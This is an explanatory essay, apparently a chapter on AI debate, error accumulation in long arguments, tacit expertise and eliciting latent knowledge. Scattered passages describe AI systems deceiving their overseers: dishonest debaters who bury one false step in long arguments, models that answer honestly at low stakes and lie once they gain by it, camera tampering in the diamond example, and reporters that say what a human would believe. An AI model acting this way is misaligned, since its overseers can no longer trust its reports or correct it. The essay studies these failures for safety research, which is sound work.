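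Barnes and colleagues chose physics puzzles for their trials partly because the concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judges. The physicist's three steps still work for their puzzle about an ice cube with an air bubble, because the air weighs almost nothing. But a layperson has to think about the bubble at nearly every step.

### How much a concept can save

Mathematicians meet the same problem when they explain proofs to each other. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) contrasts the formal definition of a proof with a practical one, a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Under the practical definition, how long a proof needs to be depends on what the reader already knows.

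In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston describes a 1980 workshop where he explained a theorem about three-dimensional spaces to professional mathematicians from several fields. He could explain parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts needed an hour's lecture before they would begin to understand them. For other parts it was the other way round. The short explanations were possible partly because a single term can replace a long description. The word "group", for example, replaces a description of a system of substitutions and the conditions it must satisfy.

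*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of saving in MathLib, a large library of definitions and theorems for the proof checker Lean. The paper compared each entry's length as written with its length after every named concept was replaced by its definition, repeatedly, until only the most basic terms remained. Entries that depend on many layers of earlier ones are not much longer as written. Their median length is roughly 50 to 120 symbols or words at almost every depth, but each extra layer roughly doubles the unpacked length. One nine-word entry unpacks to about 2 × 10^54 basic terms, and the longest entry to about 10^104.

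Reading faster helps little with this kind of growth. If each layer doubles the length, a reader a billion times faster can handle about 30 more layers in the same time, since 2^30 is about a billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) likewise concludes that AI agents a billion times faster than people would be no better at handling proofs of such lengths.

However, these figures overstate the work of finding an error. The unpacked length counts a lemma every time a proof uses it, while a careful reader would check the lemma once and remember the result. The part of MathLib that Aksenov and colleagues analysed has 463,661 entries, so checking each of them once would be an enormous but possible job. To save this work, the reader must be able to use a result from one part of the argument in another.

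### The error budget

A long argument also leaves less room for doubt about each step. Suppose that a conjunctive argument has n steps, and that the judge gives each step a probability p of being true, independently of the others. The judge should then believe that the whole argument holds with probability

$$p^n.$$

| Steps | Chance that all hold, at 99% each | Confidence needed in each step for 90% overall |
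|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 96.55% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.95% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.65% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.99% |

A judge who is 99% sure of every step can be just over 90% sure of the conclusion of the ten-step argument about ice. With the 30-step version, the same judge can be only 74% sure, although the conclusion is just as true. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this problem to David Hume and give the example of a proof in which each step has a 0.1% chance of error. After about 700 steps, the proof is more likely than not to contain an error.

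A more detailed explanation can leave the judge less sure, but that doesn't mean the shorter one justified more confidence. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes the philosopher of mathematics Jeremy Avigad, who says of long formal derivations that "strictly less information can hardly provide more confidence." In the ice example, a judge who doubts buoyancy isn't justified in being 99% sure of the physicist's first step, because it contains five steps that the judge hasn't checked. The physicist can be that sure because they have other grounds for believing the principle.

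In mathematics, a computer can check each step with almost no risk of error, so the length of the argument hardly matters. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), formalised mathematics is orders of magnitude more reliable than traditionally refereed papers. But someone first has to state the question in a formal language. A computer could check that the water level follows from the laws of fluids at rest, but the judge would still have to accept that those laws describe the glass.

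### The honest physics trees

Barnes and Christiano published some honest argument trees to compare with their dishonest ones. Each honest tree was less than half expanded and already had around 30 nodes, so a complete tree would have more than 60. If 60 nodes all had to hold, the judge would need to be about 99.82% sure of each one to be 90% sure of the whole argument.

The debaters also disagreed very little about any one leaf. In the largest disagreement, the honest debater gave a claim a probability of nearly 100% and the dishonest one gave it 96%. A dishonest debater can concede that much and still dispute the conclusion, because 30 independent steps at 96% each would leave the conclusion only 29% likely.

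Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable. A logarithmic scoring rule gives almost the same figure. Suppose the honest debater gives the claim a probability of 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. The honest debater scores ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points, more than the opponent if the claim is true, but ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points, less if it is false. So a judge who thinks the claim is less than about 98.9% likely will expect the opponent to score better.

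In the tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs", the honest debater had written more than 20 nodes but reached a leaf in only one branch. The debater expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node. Repairing it would have meant restructuring that part of the argument to cover gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

These trees are a few examples built by people studying how debates fail, and a gifted teacher might have found shorter arguments. But they show that a true answer to a puzzle with almost no mathematics can require a long argument, even from someone who understands the physics well.

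### When the expert's knowledge doesn't locate the error

An argument for laypeople may use reasoning that the expert never went through. Its length is then a bigger problem, because the expert may not be able to go straight to any mistake.

Suppose an inventor describes a wheel with hinged weights and claims that it will turn forever. A physicist rejects the idea at once because it would violate the conservation of energy. A judge who doesn't accept that law will want to hear about the forces on the weights instead. A dishonest debater can describe a machine with hundreds of parts, list the force on each and get one wrong. The physicist knows from the conservation of energy that the list must contain a mistake, but may still have to check the parts one by one to find it.

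If the physicist could apply the law separately to pieces of the machine, they could rule out one half, turn to the other and find the error within a few steps. Barnes and Christiano therefore see a problem only where the argument's structure differs so much from the expert's concepts that those concepts don't help to find the flaw.

The honest debater's own argument can have the same mismatch. If the only version the judge can follow is very long and unwieldy, the honest debater may be unable to find any mistake it contains, and so can't vouch for it.

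Experts can correctly believe a theorem while its written proof still contains an error, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston reports that experts quickly came to believe that Andrew Wiles's proof was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. An opponent in 1993 could therefore have correctly said that the proof contained an error, even though the theorem was true.

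This mismatch may be smaller for AI debaters than for people. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may lose track of their own reasoning simply because they have rarely needed to remember it. Debate training would reward a model for reasoning in a way it can explain. This is a reasonable hope, but a model might also learn to produce explanations that please the judge while still reaching its answers in some other way.

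### Errors that depend on each other

The error budget treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. If 30 steps are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them hold ranges from 70%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 99%, if all the errors always occur together. Independence gives 74%, which is close to the worst case.

An honest argument will often do better than 74%. A judge who doubts that water pressure depends on depth will doubt several of the steps about ice for that one reason, and settling it removes all of those doubts. But the debater first has to find the shared doubt by talking with the judge. Shared errors also make checking less informative, since a judge who has misunderstood pressure will misjudge every step that uses it.

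A dishonest debater can arrange the errors to be as unhelpful to the judge as possible. The formal logic tree with 1,024 leaves has exactly one false leaf, so each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who treated the leaves as independent would put the chance that all of them are true at 37%, when it is actually zero. Relaxing the independence assumption therefore helps honest arguments only if the judge can tell how the errors are related, which the judge would have to learn from the debaters.

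### Lines of evidence that support each other

An argument can also become more reliable by offering several routes to the same conclusion. Viteri and DeDeo compare a single chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps, either of which is enough. If each step fails with probability ε, the two chains both fail with probability

$$\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\right)^2.$$

At a 1% error rate per step, a single chain of 30 steps fails 26% of the time. Two independent chains of 15 steps use the same total number of steps, but both fail only 2% of the time. For the ice cube, an easy second route is to fill a glass to the brim, let the ice melt and see whether the water overflows. Most questions about what would happen if people followed an AI system's plan have no such test.

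Viteri and DeDeo studied how claims support each other in 48 machine-checked proofs and four human texts, including Euclid's *Geometry*. In their model, a reader believes a claim more if the claims that support it or follow from it seem true. The reader starts mildly inclined to trust the proof. With a 1% error rate per step, the reader became more than 99% confident of the final theorem in most of the machine-checked proofs, even though many of them contained over 10,000 linked claims.

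This is a strong reply to the error budget, but recursive debate can't easily use it. The jump to high confidence requires many paths between the same claims, so it can't occur in a chain or in a tree with limited branching. A debate that follows one path down an argument tree doesn't show the judge those connections, and showing them would take much more of the judge's time.

The model also describes how people come to believe a theorem, whether or not it is true. Viteri and DeDeo warn that people might become just as confident in a theorem with a logical mistake, and they had no collection of invalid proofs to compare. A dishonest debater could also build false claims that support each other. Later debate researchers have looked for arguments that tolerate errors in single steps. Li and colleagues credit a 2025 protocol with avoiding obfuscation for problems that split into subproblems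 in a sufficiently stable way.

### Teaching the judge

A debater could teach a concept instead of unpacking it. A judge who has accepted the principle of buoyancy can treat the first five steps about the ice as one, and can apply the principle in later arguments about boats, icebergs and ice cubes with bubbles in them without being taught it again.

Explaining an expert's background knowledge can take years. Thurston's early papers on foliations, a topic in geometry, relied on background that few readers shared, and he believes this helped drive people out of the field. For his next subject, he spent years explaining his ways of thinking and sent notes to about 1,200 people. Readers often replied that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section, whereas the judges in the physics trials had at most ten minutes. Eventually, quite a number of mathematicians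 gained a working understanding of Thurston's subject.

An AI system may be able to teach some of its concepts faster. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of the program and that seemed to be missing from human games. The teachability test alone removed 97.6% of the candidates.

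Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

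Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They had only four participants, who may have learned only to look for more surprising moves. The participants were also among the best players in the world, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a layperson could learn. Still, it suggests that a person can learn a machine's concept from examples, without a written argument for it.

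*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should track what its user knows and misunderstands, and use this to teach them over a conversation. An honest debater could use the same ability to find the step the judge doubts and explain only that one, but a dishonest debater could use it to find the false step the judge is most likely to accept.

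Teaching also requires the judge to trust the teacher. In the chess experiment, a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which was reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. In a debate, one of the two teachers is trying to mislead the judge. Each debater must therefore be able to challenge any concept the other teaches, and defending the concept may require the long argument the concept was meant to replace.

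## When confidence rests on experience instead of an argument

Some of what experts know doesn't rest on an argument. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but it is much less useful for checking the judgment of a doctor who has seen thousands of sick children and can tell at a glance that one is in danger without being able to say how.

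### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or model can use reliably without being able to state the reasons for it. The idea owes much to Michael Polanyi, who points out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people can recognize a friend at a glance, yet almost any description they give of the friend's face would fit millions of others. British police used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features to build a likeness from a witness's memory, but even that likeness was only one clue among others.

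A person may be unable to explain a skill even when the knowledge behind it is simple. In an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, which Polanyi cites, people briefly saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they couldn't correctly say which syllables came before a shock, even though the experimenters could have written the full list on a card.

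In other cases an explanation exists but doesn't help. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. When it tilts by an angle α at speed v, the rider should steer towards that side along a curve whose radius r satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

Nobody learns to ride by memorising this, and few cyclists could produce it to defend their claim that they won't fall off.

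Polanyi argues that experts can pass on skills they cannot fully state, because pupils work out for themselves what the teacher leaves unsaid. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students can't use the list until they have practised at the bedside, and they struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray.

Polanyi also calls wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable", because people always need some unstated understanding to apply a statement to the world. If he is right, even the leaves of an argument tree depend on tacit knowledge. A judge can check a leaf directly only because they already know how to recognise what it describes.

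### When an intuition deserves trust

People can feel just as sure when they know nothing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions served them well. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agreed on most points.

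Skilled intuition can be understood as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain dependable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found a range of cues they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Skilled interviewers can therefore sometimes recover the reasons an expert can't give, though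 in this case it took far more work than a debate allows.

Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which made his predictions come true.

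Confidence can feel equally strong whether or not experience justifies it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. A debater's sincere report of being 90% sure is therefore poor evidence by itself. However, even without understanding the subject, a layperson can often find out how many similar cases an expert has seen and whether the expert learned how they turned out.

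### Gut feeling about sick children

Intuition looks less impressive in general practice than in the neonatal unit. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues analysed 3,890 visits by acutely ill children to doctors in Flanders. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness. The doctor separately recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Twenty-one children later turned out to have spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

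The 3,369 children whose examination had suggested nothing serious provide the useful test of intuition. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of those six (33%) and about 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, which makes gut feeling a strong sign by medical standards.

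But serious infections are rare. Only about 0.2% of these children were seriously ill. Among the 46 whose doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, two were, or about 4%. A doctor who acted on every such feeling would have been wrong 22 times out of 23, though acting may still be worthwhile if it means a second examination. The likelihood ratio is based on only six serious infections, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

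The doctors could probably have given some of their reasons. Their gut feelings were strongly associated with parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, and with drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions. Together, the recorded features accounted for about a third of the variation in gut feeling. Surprisingly, each extra year in practice lowered the odds of a gut feeling that went beyond the examination by about 5%, and senior doctors' feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually absorb these signs into their ordinary examination, which would mean that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit with practice.

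Later studies give less support to gut feeling. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, seen by 518 clinicians in England. Once this larger study adjusted for other factors, gut feeling no longer predicted whether a child would come back. Clinicians who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children, which may have prevented some return visits. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also found that gut feeling had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infection, especially among junior doctors, although a feeling of reassurance did predict that a child had no such infection. Family doctors may see too few serious infections to learn the cues well.

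### Formulas that match or beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review of 136 such studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63 and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

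A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated how much weight they gave each of the test's 11 scales and built a formula with those weights. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only that clinician's own habits of judgement, applied the same way every time, so the clinicians' departures from those habits must have been mostly noise.

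These results reduce the number of questions on which experts are justified in being confident without an argument. They also show that an outsider can sometimes capture an expert's unstated judgement in a short formula. But a formula such as a weighted sum of 11 test scores isn't an argument. It doesn't explain why a patient is psychotic, and a layperson who trusts it does so because it has usually been right.

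Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that people judge badly in general. Most of the tasks in the 2000 review had weak or noisy cues, and the formulas often failed too. Nobody has found clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. Building a formula also requires many similar cases with a measurable outcome, so formulas are least available for the new and important questions that people would most like to ask an AI system.

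### A layperson between two experts

A layperson who can't follow the reasons can either try to settle the question anyway or try to judge the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes these as the two broad options and notes that philosophers have mostly preferred the second. They start from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree. In AI debate, both experts are usually copies of one model, so most of this evidence does little to help the novice choose between them.

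| Goldman's evidence | Two human experts | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One may answer every objection while the other can't | Skill is equal, so the judge learns only which side is easier to defend |
| Agreement from other experts | Independent opinions add weight | More copies repeat shared mistakes |
| Ratings and credentials | One may have better training | Both have the same training |
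| Interests and biases | One may gain from a false answer | Both gain from winning |
| Track record | One may have been right more often | Both have the same record |

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from an argument without following it. If one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every point and the other offers none, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. If the debaters are equally skilled copies of an AI, the difference would instead suggest that the side with the rebuttals has the better case. But an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has no specific rebuttal, so the judge may wrongly conclude that the dishonest debater has the better case.

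Asking more experts helps only if they could have caught each other's mistakes. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H. Learning that expert Y agrees multiplies the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})}.$$

Suppose the novice starts at 50% and each expert is right 90% of the time. X's opinion raises the probability to 90%. If Y reached the same view independently, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the probability rises to about 99%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that his principle doesn't hold in general. Unlike Goldman's blind followers, copies of a model can give different answers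 from run to run, so asking several copies can expose a random slip, but not a mistake they all learned in training.

Interests matter a great deal when judging human experts. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In a debate, the judge knows that one side is defending a false answer for reward, but not which side.

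A track record can't help the judge choose between two copies of the model either. It can show how often the model is right when it answers a question without an assigned side to defend. A judge who relied on that record would be trusting the model the way patients trust a good doctor, and wouldn't need the debate.

### What a track record can and can't establish

Goldman suggests that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because some claims that a layperson can't check at first become easy to check later. In his example, only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a source of knowledge that others lack.

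Suppose that a judge asks a model 20 yes-or-no questions, waits for the answers to become known and finds that the model got 18 right. A model that is right 90% of the time is far more likely to produce this record than one that guesses:

$$\frac{0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{2}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 1{,}570.$$

A judge who began by thinking the two equally likely can now be almost certain that the model isn't guessing. But the same record is only about 4.3 times as likely from a model that is right 90% of the time as from one that is right 75% of the time, so 20 questions aren't enough to tell how good the model is. If it gets 180 out of 200 right, that ratio rises to about two million. The judge is then justified in being about 90% confident in the model's answer to the next question of the same kind, without having followed any of its reasoning.

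Many important questions never produce such a record. People don't find out what a rejected plan would have done, and they find out too late about a drawback that takes 30 years to appear. Without these answers, the judge has no record to check and, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the expert has no feedback from which to develop a reliable intuition.

A track record also doesn't carry over safely to questions unlike those in it. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have skill in some of their tasks and little in others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Suppose that a judge can check 200 of a model's 1,000 answers and finds 90% of them correct, but the other 800 concern harder matters, on which the model is right only 60% of the time. The model's overall accuracy is 66%, but the judge can't learn this from the record. The record may also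 not apply to a new version of the model. Goldman treats it as only a plausible inference that proven experts can pass their expertise on to the people they train.

An expert may also have a motive to answer correctly only until the stakes are high. A model might answer honestly while the stakes are low and lie once it would gain something by lying. On low-stakes questions, it would get the same 180 out of 200 as an equally capable honest model. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, so a judge who started with a 1% belief that the model was dishonest should still hold that belief at 1% after 200 such questions, or even a million.

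The judge could plant test questions that look like the real opportunity. If the dishonest model mistook one in ten of these for the real opportunity, a judge who planted 20 would have an 88% chance of catching it lying at least once. But the judge would need to know the answers to the planted questions, and a model that could recognise every planted question would pass them all.

### Choosing between research proposals

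Deciding which research is worth doing is a good example of judgement that people find hard to explain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

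The researchers' first preferences agreed with those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, strongly confident preferences agreed 68% of the time with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the choices in these unusually clear cases.

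The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%. The best, Claude Fable 5, rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. Examples of researchers' preferences improved some models' accuracy but not others'. Models given examples often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Polanyi described this gap between seeing an expert's examples and learning what the expert sees in them.

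The discussion transcripts show which disagreements an argument could have settled. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A debater could resolve either with a quotation. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. Such expectations probably come largely from experience and would be much harder for a debater to defend in a few sentences.

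A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models did little reasoning and no web searches. A larger limitation is that the test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong, since AI safety research gives them little of the quick, clear feedback that builds reliable intuition. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, measured research quality by how quickly a paper gathers citations, but its creators suspect that this measure is flawed. Carrying out the proposals would be a direct check. The human-written proposals that *TASTE* started from each assumed four months of work by one or two people. At that scale, carrying out all 50 proposals in the final test would take at least 200 months of researchers' time.

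## 2020 to 2022: proposals for using what a model has learned without a full argument

Debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning, so Barnes and Christiano thought people would also need a way to trust what a model has learned from data without proving it again in every debate.

Suppose one debater says that, in its experience, arguments from energy work better than arguments from forces on a certain kind of physics problem, and the opponent says the opposite. Barnes told Filan that the first debater could claim its rule worked on both halves of the training examples and let the opponent choose a half to dispute. She considers this impractical because the debaters would have to go back through the data every time such a rule came up.

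### A language with no dictionary

Christiano describes a harder case in *“Unsupervised” translation as a safety problem* (2020). A model learns from plenty of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language, but sees no translations between them. It becomes fluent in both, so it should be able to explain a Klingon phrase in English, or at least say that a word probably refers to a small, somewhat frog-like animal. But no person speaks both languages, so nobody can tell which of two explanations is better.

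Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote sentences containing the word, but each is only weak evidence, and the judge would have to weigh a great many. To interpret any one sentence, the debaters must also agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard to settle. Splitting the claim therefore doesn't produce smaller claims that a judge can check.

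The model may not retain the evidence either. Someone who speaks Spanish and English can translate a word without being able to list the conversations and books they learned it from. Christiano expected such cases to become common. For example, a model might predict that a business plan will make a lot of money but have only an intuition to support the prediction.

### Learning the prior

Christiano (2020) had proposed a response in *Learning the prior*, a few months before the report on obfuscated arguments. Researchers later also called this proposal imitative generalisation. A prior is a judgement of how plausible something is before looking at the data. Many rules can fit the same training data, and which one a neural network learns depends on technical details of its training. Christiano wanted human judgements of plausibility to determine the rule instead.

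Suppose there are billions of past questions with known answers, and some new questions whose answers people want to predict. The simplest version of the proposal goes as follows:

1. Take a candidate text Z, a few pages of background assumptions, and ask people how plausible it is.
2. Show people one past question at a time and ask how likely each answer is if Z is true.
3. Train models to predict both kinds of judgement, so that people don't have to make billions of them.
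4. Search for the text with the best combined score for plausibility and for predicting the past answers.
5. Give people that text and have them answer a random sample of the new questions with its help.
6. Train a model to imitate these answers, and use it on the remaining new questions.

If D is the set of past questions x with their answers y, the search in step 4 looks for the text that maximises

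$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

The text might contain a few forecasting rules and estimates of important quantities. Nobody has to study the whole dataset, because each person considers only one question at a time. People also decide how the lessons of the past apply to the new questions. The final model only has to imitate these people on questions drawn from the same pool as its training examples, which neural networks do well.

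That still guarantees good answers only on average. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a model could give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it would probably go undetected in training. Christiano agreed and said this would need a separate solution.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the idea with photographs of dogs. The people labelling the photos know what dogs are but don't know the breeds and have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn to identify huskies by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture, and then get the huskies on grass wrong.

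In Barnes's scheme, Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photos. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and another says that any photo with snow shows a husky. Both fit the labelled photos equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so it gets the higher score. The labellers then follow the first candidate to label the new photos, including the ones with grass, and a model learns to imitate them.

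Plausibility decides between the two texts only when they predict about equally well. Suppose people find the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, which gives it a lead of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 points. Suppose also that snow is easier to recognise than a breed, so labellers give the right answer a probability of 99% with the snow rule and 95% with the description. Each husky photo then adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04 points, more to the snow rule's score than to the description's, so the snow rule is ahead after 168 photos. A large dataset with a consistent quirk can therefore outweigh people's judgement of what is plausible.

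Christiano's tentative plan for Klingon has the same structure. A helper model explains phrases to a person, who tries to guess the next word of a Klingon text, and training rewards the helper when the guess is right. A commenter noticed that if the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could give the person that word and explain nothing. People would have to penalize such help as implausible. Christiano thought even a crude prior might be enough for translation, since a helper should mostly just explain what terms mean, but he called the plan a "vague hope".

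### When the text is too long to read

A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore suggested that Z could be a library, perhaps trillions of words long, with another model producing any passage on request. Two debaters would argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to the judge. Debate would also help people decide how plausible the library was.

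This brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a debater may know that a library leads to bad predictions without being able to say which passage is at fault. Learning the prior lets debaters end a branch of an argument tree by citing a rule learned from data, but someone still has to vouch for the parts of the library that the judge never sees.

Christiano later became less hopeful about such huge texts. In replies under the post, he wrote that Z should instead be about as large as the network and reflect its structure. He set aside reading time and first asked whether the scheme could work for people with plenty of time to study Z. He also conceded that finding such a Z seemed really hard and might just be the original problem in another form.

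Besides length, another difficulty is that researchers can improve a network by small numerical adjustments but have no equally efficient way to search through texts. Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Showing someone a few huskies probably works better than describing one, but Barnes thought it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold.

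She therefore considered replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "dog ears" or "fluffy coat". A blind person could use such a network to identify dogs without working through the picture pixel by pixel. If the part labelled "husky" responded to snow and ignored ears, tail and coat, a person could see that something was wrong. But nobody knew whether labels could convey everything a large network had learned.

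The method could also select the candidate "believe whatever this neural network says", which predicts the past answers extremely well but leaves people trusting a network they don't understand. Barnes told Filan that human judgements of plausibility would have to count so heavily against this candidate that any other revealing more of the network's structure would be chosen over it. She didn't know how to arrange this, but thought it possible that debate or amplification, together with imitative generalisation, would cover every way of knowing things.

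### Eliciting latent knowledge

By the end of 2021 Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which argued that even this combination could fail. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the video correctly.

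People understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" perfectly well, even if they could never follow the reasoning behind the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers such questions from what the model already knows. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. On those cases, two very different reporters behave identically:

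- A *direct translator* converts what the model knows into human terms and reports that the diamond is gone.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe.

Any mistake in the human labels favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

Debate might help by teaching people enough to recognise subtler tampering. But Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate works as well as anyone could hope, it may leave a gap, because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train, and developers who insisted on explanations would then fall behind those who didn't.

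Imitative generalisation avoids that drawback in principle, because it searches directly for the assumptions that predict best. But the best predictor may not use human concepts. If it contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", a person who adopts it can predict the video and still not know whether the diamond is there.

The team also considered penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. This seems to count against a simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that model stays the same size as the AI grows, while translation may get harder as the AI's picture of the world moves further from the human one, so the simulator could eventually become simpler than the translator.

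These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, and they don't estimate how likely that situation is. They saw no sign that the problem was insurmountable. But if these arguments are correct, even a complete solution to obfuscated arguments would not give the judge access to everything a model knows.

### Getting answers without labels

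Later experiments looked for knowledge inside models more directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It reports that probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. But the researchers had planted these mistakes, and the best probe learned from labelled examples.

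Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without labels altogether. Their method has a model label a set of examples so that it can predict each label from all the others. It searches for the labels that maximise

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I,$$

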